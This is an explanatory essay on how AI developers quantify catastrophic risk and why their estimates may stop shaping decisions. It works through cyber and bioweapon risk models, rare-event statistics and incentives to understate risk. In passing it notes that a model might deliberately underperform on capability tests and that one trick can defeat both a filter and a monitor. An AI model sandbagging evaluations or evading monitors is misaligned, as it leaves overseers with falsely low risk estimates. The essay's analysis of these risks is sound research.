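# Why risk quantification inside AI developers tends to decay into compliance paperwork

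## What it means to quantify risk in an AI developer, and what counts as decay

Risk quantification means putting numbers on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Nuclear, aviation and space regulators have relied on such numbers for decades. In 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began adopting parts of the practice, mainly for a few severe harms such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

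Developers quantify risk mostly in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have followed. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer states and argues for its current risk levels. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months. The official purpose of this work is to inform decisions. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, write that assessments should establish how severe and how likely a harm is, and that decisions to develop or deploy a system rest on the result. The sceptical claim is that once a company has to produce the estimates routinely,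 it keeps producing them but gradually stops basing its decisions on them.

### The parts of a risk estimate

A risk estimate gives the probability and severity of a defined harm over a defined period. For example, a developer might estimate a 2% chance that, within twelve months of release, criminals will use its model to carry out a cyberattack that costs about $1 billion and that they could not have carried out without it. The 2% figure would mean very little without the harm, the period, the severity and the population that might be harmed (here, anyone in the world).

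A risk estimate depends heavily on the period it covers. A 2% chance every year comes to about 18% over ten years, if the yearly chance stays the same and the years are independent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI they suggest twelve months, which fits the business cycle but would leave out a weapons project that takes several years. The population is also hard to define. US nuclear rules consider people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society, but an AI developer sells everywhere and has no obvious boundary to use.

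The figure in the example is a marginal risk because it ends with "without it". Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what would exist otherwise. Koessler and colleagues want developers to state it in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also note that the choice of baseline is unsettled. If a developer compares its model with a world that already contains its competitors' models, almost any release can look harmless, and every competitor can reason the same way.

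Multiplying the two main parts gives the expected harm, the usual one-number summary of risk in engineering textbooks such as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*:

expected harm = probability × severity = 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million per year

This is convenient for weighing a risk against the cost of reducing it, but it hides differences between risks. A one-in-50,000 chance of losing $1 trillion also has an expected harm of $20 million, and few people would treat the two risks alike. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, therefore calls expected value a simple but insufficient definition and prefers the full range of possible losses with their probabilities. The formula fails for existential catastrophes. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out, their severity looks infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite expected harm, which can't be used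 to rank one model against another. The standard alternative comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who defined risk as a set of triplets in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. *Probabilistic risk analysis*, a glossary entry from the US nuclear regulator (the NRC), states the triplet as three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

### From a number down to a threshold

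Developers mostly state risk in coarser forms than this, and each coarser form loses something in particular.

A range keeps most of the useful information in a single estimate. If the safety team writes "1 to 5%" instead of 2%, the expected harm in the example is between $10 million and $50 million, and a reader can still compare the risk with others or check the estimate against later events. The range also shows how unsure the team is, but it doesn't show changes within it, such as a rise from 1.5% to 4%.

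A verbal rating, a risk level in words with no numerical range attached, loses much more. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written advice to President Kennedy said "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took the odds to be favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) open *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with this story. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts of political events, rounded each to the middle of a broader category, and compared the average squared gap between forecast and outcome before and after rounding. Rounding to three categories, roughly "low", "medium" and "high", made this error about 12% larger on average. For the best forecasters, the median increase was 55%. Rounding to a seven-category scale that US intelligence analysts use increased the error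 by less than 1% for forecasters as a whole, so verbal ratings lose little accuracy when there are enough categories and each has a defined range.

These questions were about elections and missile tests and were resolved within months, so the results apply only loosely to catastrophes that have never happened. If anything, the loss from imprecision should be greater for such catastrophes. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. One likely reason is that the lowest category on the intelligence scale covers everything up to 5%, so a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance get the same word.

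Words also mix the estimate with the writer's view of whether the risk is acceptable, since "low" may mean "improbable" or "low enough for me". Paté-Cornell objects to verbal ratings because they blend facts with preferences in this way, and because they give no means of combining risks that share a cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its arguments on ratings such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely". The company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts. An outsider could not tell from the words alone whether the estimate had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

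A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has undertaken to add stronger safeguards. It does not state how likely harm is. One framework graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines its critical level by capabilities that present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector", but gives no figure for "meaningful". The framework scored 0% for stating in numbers how much risk the developer would tolerate. Whether an ability leads to harm depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that test results alone cannot express risk.

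Testers can measure a model's capabilities far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates to help set those thresholds. A coarse measure is not necessarily a decayed one, since a crude threshold that reliably triggers a safeguard does more for safety than a careful probability that is only reported in an appendix.

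### Who writes, who decides and who reads

The safety team tests the model, builds the argument and writes the estimate. The product owner is responsible for getting the model to customers and has reason to avoid every week of delay. Executives hear from both and decide whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the framework, and the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk.

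Outside the company, the readers are regulators, investors and the public, sometimes with an independent reviewer in between. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was such a review, done for the evaluation group METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Investors joined these readers recently. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) records that a public statement criticising the company's risk-taking appeared the day before. Warnings to investors have to satisfy lawyers as well as engineers, and Anthropic's included the possibility that models develop too fast for adequate safety measures, as described in *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated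 Press, 2026).

Most of these outside readers see the document but not the meeting in which executives decided. Ziosi and colleagues note that little is known even about how developers decide to use a new model inside their own companies.

### What decay is, and how to test for it

A risk estimate decays when a developer keeps producing it but it no longer affects any decision. These decisions include when to launch, who gets access, which safeguards to add, how many people work on a problem, and where to set the next capability threshold. An estimate that influences even one of them has not decayed. A low estimate that lets a launch go ahead has not decayed either, provided a high one would have stopped it.

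An estimate can be wrong without having decayed. Suppose a team puts a risk at 2% when the evidence supported 0.2%, and the company delays its launch as a result. The error hurt the company, but the estimate still changed its decision. Accurate estimates can also decay if they sit unread in a folder.

Dishonesty is also different from decay, and it often suggests that a number still matters, because people have a motive to shade a number only when something depends on it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic itself argued that its earlier framework gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Habitual shading can still lead to decay once everyone knows that the figure will come out under the threshold whatever the model can do.

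Executives may also set an estimate aside for good reason, and this is the hardest case to tell from decay. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk should inform decisions but are still too unreliable to determine them. A board that finds the evidence behind an estimate thin and orders more tests has assessed the estimate and acted on that assessment. In a decayed process, nobody assesses the estimate, and the company keeps citing it as grounds for release.

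One way to separate these cases is to ask which decisions would change if the estimate were ten times higher or ten times lower. The test applies the principle, from Stanford University's *Value-of-Information*, that information has no value to people who will not change their decision. The factor of ten is only a convention, but a tenfold change should matter to anyone who was using the number, whereas managers can dismiss a doubling as noise.

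To illustrate the test, suppose two teams each estimate a 2% chance of the $1 billion cyberattack described above, using the same method and taking the same care.

The first team reports before executives have settled the launch date. It estimates a 2% chance of the attack, which a new access control would cut to 0.6%. That would remove $14 million of expected harm, and the four weeks needed to build the control would cost the company $10 million. The executives count harm to strangers at full value, so they delay the launch. If the estimate had been 0.2%, the same control would have removed only $1.4 million of expected harm, and they would have launched on time. If it had been 20%, the control would still have left a 6% chance of the attack, and they would have held the model back until they had something stronger.

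The second team files its estimate two weeks after the company has announced the launch date to customers. The model would ship on that date whether the estimate was 0.2% or 20%, though at 20% someone would rewrite the summary. O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, an extract from a handbook for managers, explains that more information is worth nothing once the decision-maker's mind is made up. The estimate would still pass the test if it shaped the safeguards for the next model, but someone would have to be able to name the safeguard.

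The test needs adjusting for large and very small risks. Ten times 30% is more than 100%, so for large probabilities one multiplies the odds instead, which raises 30% to about 81%. A very small risk can grow tenfold without giving anyone a good reason to act. UK nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as broadly acceptable below one in a million and as unacceptable above one in 10,000, so a plant at one in a billion could become ten times riskier and still be broadly acceptable. For risks this small, one keeps multiplying until a decision would change. The estimate is in use if the people in charge can name the value at which they would act, and it has decayed if no value would make them act.

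A risk report can fail the test without having decayed. Anthropic (2025) described its first risk report, which was openly a pilot, as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy because the model had not reached the relevant threshold. The report's estimates therefore had no influence to lose. A delayed release, in turn, does not prove that estimates matter. Anthropic put off a model by six weeks in November 2026 to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Executives can make that kind of decision because a safeguard is unfinished, without consulting a probability.

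### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting decay runs as follows.

1. Honest estimates are costly. They take scarce experts and a lot of time, and they often end in an embarrassingly wide range.
2. Organisations penalise candour. Whoever states a high risk plainly holds up colleagues and creates a record that may later hurt the company.
3. People can bend the numbers without detection. An estimate of a rare harm involves dozens of judgement calls, and hardly any event ever comes along to expose a bad one.
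4. Outsiders reward the document. They can check that a report exists and follows a method, which is much easier than checking whether it changed anything.

The organisation puts its effort into a report that will satisfy its readers, and makes its decision on other grounds.

Each premise removes something that would otherwise prevent decay. If honest estimates took little work, a team would have them whether or not anyone asked, and there would be an alternative to the polished version. If candour carried no penalty, the honest figure that took so much work would at least reach the people who decide. If outsiders could detect bending, reporting a falsely low number would be riskier than reporting a true high one. The fourth premise, that a company gets credit for a report even if nobody uses it, separates decay from simple neglect, because without that credit the company would stop writing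 the report.

Research outside the AI debate supports some of this. The organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March, as summarised in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), observed that organisations gather information they do not use: "They ask for reports and do not read them." They attributed this to information's role as a symbol of competent decision-making, so that a thick report reassures people whether or not it affected the choice. On the third premise, Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the subjectivity of risk estimation to get the result they want with "an added veneer of plausibility".

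The four premises do not prove the conclusion, which describes only a tendency, so a single case, such as an estimate that stopped a launch or a report that was ignored, cannot settle it. The argument also assumes that nothing counteracts the tendency. A company might counteract it by fixing the level of risk it will accept before it knows the estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommend this partly to avoid situations in which estimates are "produced but not acted upon". They acknowledge in the same paper that once an estimate can stop a launch, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to make the estimate lower.

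## What it takes to produce an honest probability of a rare harm

The case for decay starts from the premise that honest estimates of rare harms take a lot of work. A car insurer can estimate next year's thefts from last year's. But nobody has yet caused a pandemic with an AI-designed pathogen, so anyone estimating the probability of one has to combine guesses about the steps that would lead to it.

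*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for estimating the risk of harm from AI. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into quantities they can estimate, and work out the risk without AI. They then pick measurements of what AI models can do, ask experts how those abilities change each quantity, and combine the answers. The team, from the research organisation SaferAI, tried the method on cyberattacks, a fairly easy case because they happen every day and their damage can be measured in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built this way.

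### Scenarios and steps

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues group attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Their categories give 560 possible combinations, too many to model, so they drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour attacks that are already common or that AI would help with most. They admit that this biases the set towards the kinds of attack seen in the past. It would probably leave out, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-written worm. They accept the bias because their estimates cover only the next twelve months.

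Each scenario then becomes a multiplication:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $4 million of damage. The expected harm is $40 million a year. If an AI model lets each group make ten attempts a year and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $120 million a year, so the marginal risk is $80 million a year. Separating the quantities shows that most of the increase comes from the number of attempts, which a developer might limit by detecting and banning accounts.

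The chance of success has to be split further, and the nine models do this by following MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. If an attacker has to complete every step, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the ones before it. If either of two routes would be enough, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker with a 30% chance of getting in through a deceptive email and an independent 20% chance through a software flaw has a 44% chance of getting in (1 − 0.7 × 0.8).

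Breaking an attack into narrow steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match with a test of an AI model. But a finer breakdown leaves out more of the ways an attack could work. Experts may also picture different attacks at each step, so that the product of their estimates describes no attack that any of them had in mind. In a discussion under SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a member of the project says that experts often disagree about what even very narrow questions mean.

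### Data first, then judgement

Analysts can estimate the risk without AI from incident reports and historical rates, but even these data are poor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The baseline is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten before analysts add any effect of AI. The losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate.

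Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, then sent all twelve to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to the three false ones. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of past cases to compare against.

The next step is to connect what a model can do to what an attacker could achieve with it. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for this. They regard red-teaming (having experts try to get harmful behaviour out of a model) and controlled trials with human subjects as more informative, but these are expensive and go out of date when the next model appears. The experts then have to translate benchmark results into probabilities of harm. For instance, they estimate how likely it is that a criminal group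 with full access to a model could write a particular kind of malware, if a certain coding task is the hardest the model can solve. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating ability to risk.

The experts answer under a procedure called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first estimates alone, so that nobody follows the most confident person. The group then discusses the differences, everyone revises their answers, and the organisers combine the revised answers. Each answer has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Skilled forecasters join the discussion to press people on their reasons.

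For a risk model with twenty uncertain quantities, each estimated at five levels of ability, every expert must give 100 answers of four numbers each, then repeat them after the discussion, for a total of 800 numbers. Murray and colleagues report that one model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the kind of attack in question. Such people are scarce in cybersecurity and probably scarcer in biology. At a month per model, nine models could occupy the same panel part-time for nine months, while Anthropic has committed to a new risk report every three to six months.

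One way to save money is to have AI models play the experts. Murray and colleagues gave a language model five detailed professional profiles and asked it for estimates. The estimates changed sensibly when the attacker became more skilled or the defender more careful, and they closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. When the team used two benchmarks that measure similar skills, the resulting estimates of AI's effect differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This is good evidence of consistency, but the estimates could still be inaccurate because all five profiles share the blind spots of the same language model. The team also concedes that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

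### Combining the answers

Each expert has now given a range for every quantity, and multiplying all the best guesses would throw the ranges away. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value for each quantity from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the final figure is and supports statements such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year". Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with an optimist's. They arrange the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits on cyber risk.

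The resulting estimates cover narrow scenarios, and none gives the total cyber risk from a given AI model. One ransomware model predicts that attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security firms to notice, once AI models can solve nearly all of a benchmark called BountyBench. Murray and colleagues wanted a figure for the total risk, but found that experts could only estimate scenarios so detailed that each covered a small part of it. They also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so the ranges probably understate the risk where a few enormous attacks do most of the damage.

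Multiplication is also dangerous when failures share a cause. Suppose a developer has two safeguards against misuse, a filter on what users ask and a monitor on what the model answers, and each fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose that a fifth of the filter's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both rely on the same underlying model and the same trick fools it twice. Those shared failures alone make up 1% of cases. In the other 4%, the filter fails on its own, and the monitor still fails 5% of the time:

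0.05 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.012

The joint failure rate is 1.2%, almost five times the figure that assumes independence, although the filter is no worse than before. An analyst who tested each safeguard separately could not see this.

Published AI risk models mostly leave out links between their inputs. Anterola and colleagues ignore correlation between the stages of an attack, and they chose their inputs themselves, as illustrations, without a panel of experts. Murray and colleagues do not let the number of attackers rise with the chance of success, though they expect it would. They also note that every estimate in every scenario relies on tests of what the AI model can do, and that this shared dependence could outweigh every other input. If the testers didn't try hard enough, or the model deliberately performed below its ability, all the estimates would be too low.

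### A worked example: novel biological weapons

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophe from a novel chemical or biological weapon would require a well-resourced attempt, success in developing the weapon, and its deliberate or accidental release. It called each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put a probability range on each step. The figures below are as given in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blog review of the August report, except for the row that combines all three steps, which is their product.

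| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| An attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| A successful weapon is used within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Stated total per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

Mowshowitz asks how many actors the company has in mind. It appears to assume about ten, since each total is ten times the figure for one actor. The totals differ by a factor of 400 because the inputs differ tenfold for the attempt, tenfold for success and fourfold for use.

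The result reaches either end of the 400-fold range only if all three inputs are at the same extreme, which would be unlikely if they were unrelated. If each input were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of results would run from about 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 180, a thirtyfold range. But the inputs are probably related. An AI model that makes success more likely also makes an attempt more attractive, and an analyst who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about the next. The honest range is therefore between thirtyfold and 400-fold, if the input ranges are right.

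Mowshowitz thinks that, given the historical record, a 1 to 10% chance of an attempt is too low for large states that expect to succeed. He thinks a 5 to 20% chance of use is far too low once one counts accidents. He also thinks the chance of success must depend on how much help AI gives, and that a fixed range can't show how the risk grows as models improve.

Specialists disagree most openly about the success step. One question is how far weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn in a laboratory and can't easily write down. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this need as a barrier. Its main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. A 2024 review co-written by Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs found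 the research on AI and biological risk speculative and methodologically immature. It concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate danger. Those models are long out of date, but the complaint about weak evidence has held up better. Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists needed for a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the expert tests behind this finding may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

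A less exotic harm allows a more tightly specified estimate. In GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti estimates the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. It might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti specifies what AI would have to be able to do for the risk to reach that level, so a developer can test for it. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical limit for biological risk but concluded that the evidence was too thin.

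### Why events can hardly correct the number

A weather forecaster who says "10%" too often finds out within a season. To see how long it takes for a rare catastrophe, suppose one analyst puts the yearly risk from each developer at 2% and another at 0.2%, and that nothing happens. A quiet year has a probability of 0.98 on the first view and 0.998 on the second. Each quiet year therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.998 / 0.98, or about 1.018. To reach odds of 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, one needs *n* such years, where

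(0.998 / 0.98)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln(0.998 / 0.98) ≈ 165

That is 165 developer-years without an event. Ten developers would take sixteen and a half years to accumulate that record, assuming they all carried the same constant risk, independently of one another. In practice, developers replace their models every few months, which can change the risk. A catastrophe would be more informative than a year without one, but a single catastrophe would favour the 2% estimate by only ten to one.

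Testing the novel-weapons figures would take much longer. They describe a total across all actors, so the records of separate developers can't be added together. It would take about 1,500 years without an event for the evidence to favour 1 in 20,000 per decade over 1 in 50 per decade by 20 to 1. Someone who publishes either number can be confident that nobody will prove it wrong. This supports the third premise in the case for decay, that people can bend the numbers without detection, although careful estimates are just as hard to disprove.

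The steps inside an estimate can be easier to check. The same arithmetic applies to attempts as to years. Suppose two analysts disagree over whether 2% or 0.2% of deceptive emails get an attacker into a network. If 165 emails in a row fail, that favours the lower figure by 20 to 1, and a large company may receive that many in a day. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers, and to compare their models with security firms' records. They say this will be difficult because AI models and attacks are both changing fast, and it's hard to tell which change caused which. Most of the steps toward a novel biological weapon are rare and secret, so they are harder to check.

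There is a further problem with very small estimates, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable*, published in 2010. Any estimate assumes that the analysis behind it is sound. The full probability has to include the chance that it isn't:

P(harm) = P(harm if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

The low end of the novel-weapons range is 1 in 20,000. If there is a 5% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 50, the total risk is 0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 1 in 950. More than 95% of that comes from the second term. Searching for mistakes would reduce the total, but it would hardly change if the analysts worked for another year and cut their own estimate tenfold.

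A 5% chance of a serious mistake is plausible. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people could use those platforms. In February 2026, while the filters were still off for this traffic, the company published its case that its safeguards were sufficient. An analyst could have measured the filters' failure rate to three decimal places without discovering the gap.

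### Whether to use numbers at all

Some scholars conclude that estimating these probabilities is premature. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that one can only assign probabilities to events one can describe. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and how to count it, after more than a century of building the vocabulary and reporting systems. For advanced AI, many of the possible harms have not happened and nobody has thought of them. Careful probabilities for a list of harms are then of limited use, because the list may omit the one that eventually occurs.

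Murray and colleagues use a type of network that normally includes a "leak" term, a small probability for routes to harm that the analyst hasn't modelled. They set the term to zero to keep the calculation simple, though they acknowledge that other routes exist. A positive value would be more honest, but no incident report or benchmark can help anyone choose one.

The other objection is false precision. A risk estimate of "2%" looks like a measurement even when it is three people's guess, and it tends to lose its range as it moves from the technical appendix to the summary and then to a slide. An executive who sees it next to a 2% server failure rate may trust both equally, though only the failure rate is based on data from thousands of servers. On this view, a company that writes "low, with substantial uncertainty" at least doesn't claim to know more than it does.

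This objection is strong against a single number but much weaker against a range with its inputs shown. In February, a reader who thought Anthropic was too optimistic could only reply that "highly unlikely" seemed wrong. In August, Mowshowitz could name the inputs that looked too low and explain why. The uncertainty was just as large in February, but it was harder to see, since two people who both said "unlikely" might have differed a hundredfold without finding out. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can at least be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the damage stays flat, someone has to recheck the inputs, whereas a "significant" increase is compatible with almost anything. SaferAI expects its first estimates to be imperfect, as those of the pioneering reactor safety study WASH-1400 were in the 1970s, and hopes they will provoke specific disagreements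 that improve the next ones.

Carpenter and colleagues also support using numbers. They want one group to write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group, insurance underwriters, to price them, repeatedly, so that the list of imagined harms keeps growing. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it had them estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. The approach is still expensive, and GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities might lead to harm.

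A probability range may still be too wide to guide a decision. Suppose a novel weapon would do $200 trillion of damage, about ten times a rough estimate of $20 trillion for COVID-19. Expected harm is then $400 billion a year at the top of Anthropic's range and $1 billion at the bottom. The first figure would justify extraordinary restrictions on what biologists may ask a model, while the second might not justify the research delays those restrictions would cause. But the calculation does show where further work would help more. Settling the probability of an attempt would shrink the range from 400-fold to 40-fold, while settling the probability of use would shrink it only to 100-fold.

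## Why people inside an organisation pay a price for stating a risk plainly

Suppose a safety team estimates that the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 2%. The executives will see that figure only if somebody writes it down, and that person has reasons to write a smaller one. Because the team's estimate is already small, very little pressure is enough to make the writer round it down to zero.

### How a small penalty erases a small probability

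The usual grade for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency, which scores 0.16 if he loses it and 0.36 if he stays. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of

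p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting q = p, which makes the other term zero. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule.

Now add a personal cost of *kq* for reporting a high number. Here *k* is the cost of declaring disaster certain, on a scale where the worst possible Brier score is 1. The forecaster wants to minimise

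(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + kq

The slope of this expression is 2(q − p) + k, which is zero when q = p − k/2. The forecaster therefore subtracts k/2 from the honest figure, whatever its size. If k is 0.04, someone who believes the risk is 50% reports 48%, and hardly anyone would notice. Someone who believes it is 2% reports zero, which adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to the expected score and reduces the personal penalty by 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008. With any larger k, this person would still report zero, since nobody can report less.

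The logarithmic score penalises false zeros much more heavily than the Brier score does. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so the penalty is infinite if an event occurs after a forecast of zero. Under this rule, no finite *k* can lead a forecaster who believes the risk is 2% to report zero, and a *k* of 0.04 lowers the report only to about 1.92%. Reporting 0.2% instead of 2% adds 0.028 to the expected penalty, compared with 0.0003 under the Brier score, and the different units of the two scores explain only a small part of that gap. Friedman and colleagues preferred the Brier score partly because 19% of their forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and they would have had to alter those before applying the logarithmic score.

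Neither score helps much with a rare catastrophe. At 2% a year, there is a 67% chance that a twenty-year career passes without one. A forecaster who said "zero" every year would then retire with a perfect record under either rule, ahead of the honest colleague who said 2%. If the forecast covers a longer period than the career, nobody scores it, but the forecaster still incurs the penalty *kq* on the day of the report. If there is only a chance *r* that anyone ever scores the forecast, the best report under the Brier score is *p* − *k*/(2*r*). With *r* at 10%, a *k* of 0.004 lowers the best report of a 2% risk to zero.

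Real penalties rise less smoothly than *kq*. If any estimate above 1% triggers a delay, an estimator faces the full penalty just above 1% and is tempted to report 0.9%. The model's score stands for everything an estimator gains from being right, including professional pride, which may matter a lot. Whether the model describes real organisations depends on whether people are in fact penalised for candour.

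### What mock juries did to companies with a risk analysis

After passengers suffered severe burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, a Los Angeles jury in 1999 ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The plaintiffs' lawyers had a GM memo that weighed the cost of preventing fuel fires against the value of the lives lost. One juror told reporters that people seemed to be just statistics to the company.

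In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for having analysed a risk. He gave 489 jury-eligible people one of several versions of a car accident case. In the case, the company had not made a $40 million safety improvement to the car's electrical system, which would have cost $400 per car and prevented ten expected deaths at $4 million each. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard jury instructions and said whether they would add punitive damages, and how much. In a sequel with 206 people, Viscusi (2002) varied how the company used or defended its analysis. The results below are as reported in Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

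| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: analysis used, with an explanation of its benefits | 76% | $1 million |

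The US road safety regulator used the same $3 million figure at the time. By the regulator's own standard, a fix that cost $4 million per life saved was not worth making, so the company had used the right method and reached the right answer. The mock jurors still fined it ten times as much as a company that had done no such analysis. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million served as an anchor, which the jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously.

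In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun found this unsurprising given the public anger over the Ford Pinto, which Ford had declined to make safer at a cost of $11 per car. One reason to discount the amounts is that the participants answered a survey, without hearing a defence lawyer or deliberating with other jurors. Professional judges may also be less severe, since the state judges whom Viscusi also surveyed were less likely to expect zero risk. And the real GM memo deserved some of the anger it caused, because it used a value of about $200,000 per life, a thirty-fifth of the figure that Viscusi considers right. At that figure, preventing the fires was worth $77 per car, and the plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59.

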